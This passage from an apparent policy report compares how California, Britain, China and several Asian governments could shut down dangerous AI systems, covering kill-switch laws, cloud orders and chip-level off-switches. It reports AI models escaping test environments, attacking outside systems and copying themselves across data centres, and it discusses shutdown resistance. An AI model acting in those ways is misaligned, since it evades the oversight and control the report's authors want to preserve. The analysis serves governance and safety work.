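The plan handles the problem of evidence better than most alternatives. Licensed outside organisations would test models throughout training and deployment and send state regulators their unredacted findings. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 if a catastrophe was imminent. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) adds that reportable incidents would include losses of control like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

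A short reporting deadline helps only if staff recognise an incident. The OpenAI responders who let the test continue on 27 June might not have filed a report. Outside testers with access to the records could have noticed the problem without relying on OpenAI's staff.

The quality of this evidence depends on the testers' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories. The agency suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. That would help, although few people have the skills for this work and many of them may hope to work for a laboratory.

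Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, they would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent organisations would test them periodically. The tests would check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Testing could not start soon because the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving the organisations.

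Al Bayan reports that the agency acknowledges it would be difficult to disable models already running on independent servers. SB 1047 had the same limit in 2024.

California can reach hosted models much more easily than most governments can, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A company there could obey an order by switching off servers in Texas or Virginia, but it might argue that the US Constitution does not let one state shut down a product for the whole country. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that affected farmers in other states, but that law applied only to meat sold in California. An order limited to users in California would be easier to defend but, like a European recall, would leave the model running elsewhere.

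### What has to happen before it becomes law

The recommendations have no legal force, and California still cannot order an emergency shutdown on its own authority. The legislature was out of session when Newsom released them, and CalMatters reported that members could not propose new bills until 7 December. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and plans to introduce AI safety legislation there. Federal legislation could override parts of what California decides.

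The next governor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, supports the plan and promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's earlier group of AI experts, welcomed progress on issues such as independent evaluation, but CalMatters quotes no endorsement from him of the shutdown power. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to bring it into force immediately.

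## A British proposal to shut down data centres in an AI emergency

California's plan relies mainly on developers to switch off their own models. In Britain, a group of MPs and peers proposed in 2026 that a minister should also be able to close the buildings where AI models run. This power would depend on a building's location, regardless of who paid for it, so a country with few frontier developers could still use it. Supporters tried to add the power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's cyber security rules. *Regulating data centres*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the Bill would for the first time give certain data centres legal duties to protect their systems and report serious incidents.

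### What the amendment would allow

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed the power as New Clause 12. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent. Sobel worked on it with ControlAI, which Computer Weekly describes as a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

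In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel says that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre". Ministers have no shutdown power specific to AI, but they do have general emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 they can make temporary regulations that ban activities or requisition property, and the Bill would let them give directions to regulated companies on national security grounds. A minister might be able to use either power against a data centre, but neither was designed to stop an AI system, and operators would not have practised stopping one.

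Under New Clause 12, regulations could let the Secretary of State, a senior minister, order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised an important network or information system.
- An AI system run from a data centre caused this or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

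The minister could therefore act before a catastrophe, but only after a network had been compromised. Sobel told MPs that the power would also cover the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Under his wording, it would apply only after such a system had compromised a network. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* promotes the clause as possibly the first definition of superintelligence in law, but the term appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament.

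The regulations would also have to require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these rules would be an offence. After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have seven days to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate. Before reopening, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another, which the American AI Kill Switch Act does not require.

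The right to go to the High Court applies only when the minister suspects an operator of breaking the rules and uses enforcement powers, such as closing its premises. The court could then cancel the measures or order compensation. The clause provides no appeal against the original shutdown order, although a company could still seek ordinary judicial review.

Even if the amendment had passed, a government that disliked the idea could have declined to create the shutdown power, because the amendment provides only that regulations "may" confer it.

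### Why the government refused

MPs debated New Clause 12 on 16 June but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes that day, all on other proposals, before the Bill went to the House of Lords.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a new version there in August. The text in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) extends the duties to "AI providers", which deploy AI systems on a substantial scale, and adds prison terms of up to two years for breaking the rules. It also covers emergencies caused by any AI system operating from a data centre. Sobel's version covered only systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, so it would not have covered an unreleased prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

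Peers debated the idea on 1 September in Grand Committee, where one member's objection can block an amendment. The government rejected the idea ten days later. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and it was considering whether the most serious risks needed further measures.

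The government is right that a British order cannot stop a model worldwide, but an emergency may not require that. If agents in a data centre near London were attacking the electricity grid, switching them off would help even if harmless copies kept running in Texas. The government's argument is much stronger when a model can move its work abroad.

Other critics pointed out that victims had discovered some AI attacks only months later, when the intrusions were largely over. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was better to have shutdown switches than not, but urged British politicians to focus on persuading the United States to slow AI development. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Sobel planned a separate bill to "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI".

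The government instead tabled its own amendment on 19 October to find out how AI cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

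When MPs later debated the Bill, it included an AI clause that peers had added. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He objects that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. The clause could still give a minister some of the evidence needed for a shutdown order, but it does not grant the power to stop anything.

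### Carrying out a shutdown

Before closing a data centre, a minister with the power to do so would have to know which one to close. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) describes the Bill's requirement that operators give regulators details such as names and addresses. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan explains that the Bill covers data centres based on their capacity, and partially covers smaller ones that supply essential services.

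A list of buildings does not show which models run inside them. A developer may rent computing power from a cloud company, which may rent space from a landlord. The landlord can see how much electricity a tenant uses but usually not what software it runs. Sobel's version puts the duties on the data-centre operator, which might be able to cut off a tenant but not single out one model. Clement-Jones's version is better here because it also covers the company providing the AI.

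The order then has to reach somebody who can carry it out, and it could come at any hour. Staff must also be able to confirm that it is genuine, because otherwise someone could easily use a forged order to attack a hospital's computers. Both needs are good reasons for the secure line and the exercises.

The operator also has to decide what to cut:

| What the operator cuts | What it stops | What may continue | Who else loses service |
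|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's cloud account | The model on that company's machines | Copies at other cloud companies | The developer's customers |
| The AI servers' network connection | New requests and attacks on outside systems | Programs on the isolated servers | Anyone sharing those servers |
| The building's network connection | All traffic in and out | Programs inside the building | Every tenant |
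| The building's power | Every computer inside | Copies in other buildings | Every tenant |

Data centres have batteries and diesel generators that keep them running when the mains supply fails, so to cut the power, the operator has to shut those down too. A sudden loss of power also erases the computers' working memory, which might include evidence of what an agent was doing. Isolating the AI servers from the network is usually a better first step, unless the agents are damaging something on the same isolated network.

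Finally, officials would need to check that the work had not moved elsewhere. A fall in the building's electricity use would show that its machines had stopped, but only the developer and its cloud companies could say whether the work had restarted in another building. Even they might not know immediately, as OpenAI's ten-day search for its own prototype showed.

### When only one country acts

Suppose a developer runs 300 agents in London, 200 in Dublin and 500 in Virginia. Some begin attacking British water companies, and the British government orders the London data centre to shut down.

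The developer stores the agents' instructions and progress at all three sites, an ordinary precaution against fires and power cuts. Its software treats the London shutdown as a breakdown and restarts the 300 agents on spare machines in Dublin and Virginia. Within minutes all 1,000 are running again, or 900 if the other sites have room for only 200 more. Either way, the attack can continue from abroad, and British officials have closed the only site they could have inspected.

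Under a better plan, Britain would first order the developer to stop the agents everywhere and disable automatic restarts. If the developer refused, Britain would ask the Irish and American governments to help. Meanwhile, the water companies would block the attacks. Shutting down data centres in London would work best if the agents ran only there, for instance because a contract required their data to stay in Britain.

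Britain's reliance on foreign cloud companies makes this cooperation harder to avoid. In Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cites the competition regulator's estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that British firms should depend less on foreign technology. Ministers would find a British-owned cloud company easier to deal with, but moving essential services to one would take years and would not give Britain control over copies of a model held abroad.

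### Hospitals and banks in the same building

Closing a data centre that serves many customers could do more immediate harm than the AI system inside it. In July 2022, a heatwave knocked out both data centres used by Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital group. Staff had to work on paper, patients missed appointments and operations, and restoring all the systems took weeks. A bank might likewise lose the ability to process payments or access customer accounts.

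The damage can also spread far from the data centre. During the committee debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer cited the October 2025 Amazon Web Services outage to illustrate how much disruption a cyberattack could cause. The outage began with a technical fault in Virginia and disrupted British banks and the tax authority's website.

A building used only for AI would be safer to close than one with other tenants, although a hospital might depend on a model running there. In a mixed building, the operator could limit the damage by keeping AI servers on separate power and network connections. The amendment lets a minister target an AI system instead of a whole data centre, but does not expressly require the minister to choose the narrower option or check which essential services would fail. It also does not guarantee compensation for other tenants. The emergency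 exercises should include those tenants, because a hospital needs to find out beforehand whether its backup is in the same building.

### Orders to cloud companies

A cloud company can suspend one customer without shutting down the data centre for everyone else. Amazon, for example, removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from its cloud in June at Anthropic's request. Suspending an account can take minutes if the company knows which one, though finding every copy of a model may take longer.

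The legal side is less developed. A cloud company must know who its customers are to act against the right one, and a dangerous customer may use a false name or rent from several companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. The rule would improve the records but would not by itself give officials the power to stop a model.

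A government that can give orders to cloud companies could use that power against a developer it disliked, as the Pentagon's attempted ban on business with Anthropic suggests. It could also cut off a foreign country. Onwurah cited the Fable 5 order as a reason to worry about relying on American providers. A law could reduce these dangers by requiring evidence about a particular model, a short time limit and a quick hearing for the customer.

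### Registers of chip locations

Rented accounts change quickly, but advanced AI chips are expensive physical objects that governments might be able to track. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) discusses tracking shipments from the manufacturer, building location checks into chips, inspecting data centres and concentrating chips in a few registered sites. It considers a halt that governments coordinate internationally, which would avoid the problem of agents restarting in Dublin.

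A chip can give evidence of its location by replying to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs the reply with a secret digital key so that another machine cannot easily impersonate it. If the reply arrives within five thousandths of a second, the signal cannot have travelled more than 1,500 kilometres there and back, because nothing travels faster than light. The chip must therefore be within 750 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer, provided nobody has stolen its key. The method could show that a chip near London was not in Shanghai, but not which building it was in or what it was running.

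Some of this technology exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built optional software to estimate which country its chips were in. A compulsory scheme would need a law. The Chip Security Act, which the US senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on advanced chips for export. Exporters would also have to report evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

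The bill targets smuggling and, as introduced, does not create a power to switch off chips. But its location checks would help officials find hardware that a shutdown order had missed. Officials would need sales records and inspections to track older chips that lack suitable security features. A complete register would also help spies and saboteurs, and a government could use it to monitor companies for commercial advantage, so access would have to be tightly limited.

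### Off-switches built into chips

An off-switch in the chip could stop a model even if the data centre's operator refused to help. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each AI chip. The chip needs a digitally signed licence to work. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence that matches it, so nobody can reuse an old one. An attacker who physically tampers with the chip would have to defeat many blocks.

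If chip licences expired regularly, the authority could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. This would be more reliable than sending a shutdown signal, which somebody could block by disconnecting the chip from the internet. But a week-long licence could leave an agent running for up to seven days. Hour-long licences would shorten that delay but make hospitals and businesses depend on hourly renewals.

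Such a switch would also work on open-weight models, because the chip would stop whatever it was running. No company would need to find every copy of the weights. But people could still run smaller models on older chips or ordinary computers without the switch.

Petrie's switch exists only as a design, so governments cannot order it yet. He argues that manufacturers could build the blocks from standard circuit components and include them in the next generation of AI chips. Designing, testing and manufacturing a new chip normally takes years, and data centres would take longer to replace their existing chips. If the first protected chips went on sale in 2029 and customers kept older ones for five years, unprotected chips bought in 2028 would run until 2033.

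The greatest danger is that whoever controls the licences could shut down hospitals, companies or a foreign country's computing. A thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to banned users, and an attacker who disabled the licensing service could stop everybody's chips. Nvidia similarly argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The risk is real, although Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding such controls.

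Sharing control among governments would help only if they chose the rules carefully. If any one government could renew a chip's licence, no government could stop the chip alone, but if renewal needed every government's approval, any one of them could shut down everybody's chips. Requiring a majority would avoid both extremes, but the governments would have to agree before an emergency on who got a vote.

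## China, where the state funds and supervises AI companies

The Chinese government invests heavily in AI companies and can suspend the services they offer to the public. The British government finances few AI developers and rejected a power to shut down their models. China is therefore a good test of whether public investment gives a government the power to stop a dangerous model, although a government can have both without one leading to the other.

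### How much the state invests

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds put about $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, a fifth of the $912 billion they invested across all industries. National and local governments set up these investment funds to earn a return and to steer money towards industries they want to grow. The government usually supplies only part of the capital and seeks the rest from state-owned companies, banks and private investors.

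Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025. State guidance funds invested about fifteen times that amount, but over 24 years. The guidance funds averaged about $7.7 billion a year, while private investment averaged about $10.1 billion a year between 2013 and 2025.

Even these averages are rough. Guidance funds became common only in the mid-2010s, so most of the $184 billion probably went out in the later years. The two datasets may also count different firms as AI companies, and some of the money in guidance funds is private. State funding has continued since the period the estimate covers. In March 2025, China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other new technologies.

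The state has supplied a large share of the outside investment in Chinese AI, whereas the US government's awards averaged about $1.7 billion a year. But the companies behind China's most popular chatbots depend little on the state's guidance funds. ByteDance, which created TikTok, and the online retailer Alibaba pay for their AI mostly with money from their other businesses.

### Permission to operate and orders to stop

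Since August 2023, companies have had to register with regulators and pass a security assessment before releasing any generative AI service to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reliable. Similar duties for recommendation algorithms date from 2022, according to the law firm Han Kun. Chinese regulators therefore have something close to aviation regulators' power to require approval in advance, which American AI regulators lack.

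The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a government agency and an office of the Communist Party. Under the 2023 rules, officials can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation. The CAC can also have network operators block a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules.

New rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, add more detailed powers. The full text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated into Japanese, gives several parties a role in stopping a service:

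| Who acts | What they can or must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Limit or suspend the service after finding a major safety risk, and keep the records | 24 |
| App store | Refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules | 25 |
| Provincial regulator | Order a missing safety assessment and inspect the company | 27 |
| Regulators and police | Summon the company's head and require it to remove a risk | 29 |
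| Regulators and police | Suspend new sign-ups, or order the company to stop the service if it refuses to comply or the case is serious | 30 |

The provider's own duty to suspend a risky service is unusual, and California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about $30,000, and only for violations that harm people's life or health. ByteDance could easily pay that every day. The order to stop gives the rules their force, because officials can also act through app stores and networks if a company ignores it.

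The CAC used this power against the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021. It barred Didi from signing up new users two days after the company listed its shares in New York, and two days later it told app stores to remove the app. People who already had the app could keep using it. Didi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion a year later and could sign up new users again in January 2023. Its largest shareholders were SoftBank and Uber, so the CAC's power over Didi did not come from funding it.

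### How ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew their custom agents

The July 2026 rules apply to AI services that imitate a human personality and offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship. The CAC published its first draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments for about a month. It issued the final version with four other departments on 10 April (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Companies had more than three months to prepare.

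ByteDance and Alibaba gave users less than two weeks' notice that they would remove agent features from their chatbots. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance told Doubao users on the night of Friday 3 July that it would take the chatbot's agent feature offline on 15 July. On Saturday morning, Alibaba gave Qwen users until 10 July for human-like and user-created agents, and until 15 July for other agent functions. Tencent had already made a similar change to its chatbot Yuanbao in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*.

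The apps called these features agents, though many only held conversations without using tools. Users could turn the general chatbot into a tutor, assistant, fictional character or virtual partner with a fixed name and way of speaking. The chatbots themselves stayed online. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao, which has more than 300 million monthly users, let people view and export their old conversations until 15 October. Qwen users lost access to theirs when the features shut down.

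The companies decided on the shutdowns themselves, although The Decoder's headline says that China forced them. Neither the rules nor any published order required the companies to withdraw every custom agent. The rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults, and they do not cover tutors, work assistants and customer service bots that involve no continuing emotional interaction. Doubao attributed its change to "product function adjustments".

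Compliance is still the most likely reason, given the dates. A provider must identify minors, watch for signs of addiction, remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone appears suicidal. It must also assess the safety of a human-like service before launching it. It would be hard to tell which of the millions of user-made characters inside a general chatbot were covered. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Fable 5's foreign users.

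Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, told Ma and Zhang that the companies might also want to spend less on products with little commercial future. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. Moving the service there would limit the strictest duties to a smaller product.

A company that wanted to restore its custom agents would have to assess their safety and send a report to the provincial regulator. That is a clearer procedure for restoring a product than Anthropic had in June. Officials had months to write the rules, and the danger was emotional dependence, so the case is weak evidence of how China would handle an emergency. But it does show that Chinese regulators can get a popular feature withdrawn without a public order.

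### Extending the emergency-response system to AI

China has a general emergency system for sudden dangers such as earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers the country must monitor and prevent.

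TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, applied the four phases to generative AI in nonbinding guidelines it issued that September. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Suppose an AI agent starts copying itself onto other companies' servers. Its developer should already have tested for this ability and prepared a response. Monitoring should then detect the copying. To contain it, the developer would suspend access to the model, and cloud companies would cut off the machines running the copies. Investigators would then work out what had failed and change the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues propose measures of this kind for each phase of such an incident, but Chinese law does not yet require most of them.

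Zhang and colleagues find that preventive work is the least developed. The compulsory assessments mainly cover content and ordinary security, so a model can pass without anyone checking whether it could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. Developers also do not have to decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous or what they would do if a model acquired them. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make both a condition of registration. They acknowledge that this would mostly improve prevention and warning, and that response and recovery need further work.

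Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, voluntarily promised in December 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use. But a survey by the research group Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that only three of thirteen developers had published results from their risk tests.

In a May 2026 policy, officials named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. A compulsory safety standard for agents is in preparation. On 14 September the authorities released a third version of their AI safety framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). That week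 China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the state security minister wanted a comprehensive risk control system quickly, which suggests that he did not think China had one.

Another weakness is that the 2023 and 2026 rules cover services offered to the public but not internal testing. Neither would have applied to a Chinese equivalent of the unreleased OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face. A senior CAC official warned on 1 September about models that break out of test environments and attack outside systems. Police could investigate such an attack under other laws if they learned of it.

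### Whether the power comes from the money

Most of the Chinese state's power over a deployed service comes from licensing and political control. The July rules apply equally to companies with and without state investors. The CAC could have issued them even if the guidance funds had never invested in AI, and ByteDance would have had the same reasons to obey. Without the state's legal powers, a fund with a minority stake could complain to the board or refuse to invest again, but it could not take a chatbot offline.

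Political control makes the state's legal powers stronger in practice than they are in written law. Chinese companies can sue a government agency, but large technology companies very rarely do, because the officials they would be suing also decide whether they can launch their next product. Anthropic could refuse a telephone request from the White House and challenge the Pentagon in two courts. Alibaba is much less able to resist the CAC, which helps explain why a new rule can be enough to make a company comply without an order.

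State-owned companies run China's main telecommunications networks, which makes it easy to block a service, although Western governments can also order private networks to block websites. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. The purchase provided very little funding, so the stake is better understood as another form of political control.

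The state can also tell the organisations it owns to stop using a product. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Zhang and colleagues describe how central regulators quickly restricted it in government agencies and state-owned companies because of data security concerns. The national cybersecurity response centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Public ownership was useful because OpenClaw's code was freely available, so no single company could withdraw it. Private users could still run their copies.

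Public investment might even make officials slower to stop a model. A legal study that Zhang and colleagues cite argues that the Chinese government's roles as investor, customer and regulator conflict. A city whose fund owns part of an AI company loses money if a regulator shuts down the company's main product. The government also wants the industry to grow, and in the July rules it promises "tolerant and prudent" supervision.

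### Chinese models outside China

These powers are much weaker abroad. The July rules cover services for the public inside China, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft left out products aimed at overseas users. Beijing could still pressure a Chinese company over a service the company hosts for foreigners, since its managers and many of its servers are in China.

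The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can do very little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July breach, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. The CAC could order Z.ai to remove the weights from its website and order Chinese app stores to drop any product built on them, but copies that Hugging Face or an attacker had already downloaded would keep working.

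These models can also do dangerous things that nobody asked them to do. The Standard reports that in August Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The test does not show that Kimi K3 would escape from an ordinary user's computer.

Beijing has its best chance to stop an open-weight model before the developer publishes the weights. Registration only partly uses that chance, because it is required when a developer offers a service to the Chinese public, and Zhang and colleagues cite a review in *Science* that describes exemptions for open-source AI as a central part of China's approach. A foreign government worried about a Chinese model, as many were about DeepSeek, has to rely on whatever it can block at home.

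## Grok, DeepSeek and the limits of national blocks

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people were using to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. A year earlier, Italy had acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek's app over privacy. xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it could change the chatbot for everyone at once. Italy could block DeepSeek's app but not its model, because the company had published the model's weights.

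### How the Grok images came to light

xAI had built Grok into X, Musk's social network. Users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok's account posted the result in public. Outsiders could therefore study the problem without logs or permission from the company. Computer Weekly describes a study by the non-profit AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

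The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images within days, according to a report carried by LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The totals are uncertain, but the safeguards had clearly failed. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

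### Three blocks and their legal grounds

| Country | Block began | Legal ground | Access returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Ministerial regulation on online services | 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Obscene and non-consensual images, including of minors | 23 January |
| Philippines | 16 January | Reportedly a law on child sexual abuse material | Announced 21 January, confirmed 23 January |

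Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) says the Indonesian ministry also required X to explain the harm Grok was causing. Malaysia's communications regulator said it had restricted Grok temporarily because of repeated misuse, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026).

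The legal basis for the Philippine block is less clear. *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*, an article in the student newspaper FEU Advocate, reports that the technology secretary relied on the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009. A 2022 law had already replaced that act, so either the newspaper or the secretary probably cited the wrong one. Making child pornography is a crime under both laws.

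Blocking Grok did not necessarily cut off the version inside X. *Grok blocked* (2026), from Nusantara Notes, a newsletter about Indonesia, describes still being able to use Grok there two days after the order. This is one person's experience, but the problem is general. Internet providers can block the address of Grok's own website, but the version inside X shares an address with the rest of the social network. To cut off that version, a government has to either persuade X to disable it or block all of X.

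All three governments relied largely on the company's assurances when they restored access. In Malaysia, X met officials on 21 January and confirmed that it had taken the required measures, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Philippine cybercrime centre said the developer had promised that Grok would stop manipulating images (Interaksyon, *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes*, 2026). Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026) adds that the new safeguards included tighter limits on requests about real people. Indonesia required a written commitment, and an official quoted by APSN (2026) said the ministry would keep checking whether X's measures worked.

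### Which pressure came before each change

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). On Thursday, xAI announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, though CalMatters (2026) dates the change to Friday. No country had blocked Grok yet, so the blocks cannot explain this first change. It was also a strange remedy, since anyone willing to pay could still use the feature.

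xAI announced a larger change late on Wednesday 14 January. It said Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs to show real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general had announced another earlier that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

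Too much happened in five days to tell from the dates which pressure mattered most. A new filter also takes time to build, so xAI may have started work before some of these announcements. The Philippine block came two days after the change and so cannot have caused it, but it may have contributed to the later promise to stop manipulating images.

The announcement also promised more than the company had delivered. The Associated Press article *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reports that on 15 January free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's own website and app. A free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters also found Grok kept making sexualised images even when told that the subjects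 had not consented. Governments that restored access could have run similar tests and published the results.

Ofcom got one change that it had no clear power to order. The Online Safety Act covers illegal images that people share on X, but Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, without searching the web, largely falls outside the act unless it can produce pornography, in which case the main duty is to keep children out. Yet after talks with Ofcom, xAI also stopped the standalone service from generating or showing real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom said that by October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had blocked British users from viewing or making pornographic images there.

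### The investigations took longer

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only in the most serious cases of continuing failure. It says it is unlikely to do this routinely because of the effect on free expression. Nine months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional view on whether the company had broken the law. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem.

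California moved faster. On 16 January its attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the images immediately. The letter, described in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), cited the state's civil laws and the criminal ban on child sexual abuse material. Such a letter warns of legal action but, unlike a court order, does not compel a company to stop.

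The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the relevant duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. Officials would also examine whether X should have sent them a risk report before it launched Grok's features, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

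Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely connected to it. If she is right, the law required the company to look for this danger months before outsiders found it. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December.

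A more direct rule had taken effect the day before. The AI Act now bans systems that generate intimate images without consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable. One day is too short to judge a ban, but many of these tools run on open-weight image models, so an operator whose site is closed can put the same model on another.

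### Italy's order against DeepSeek

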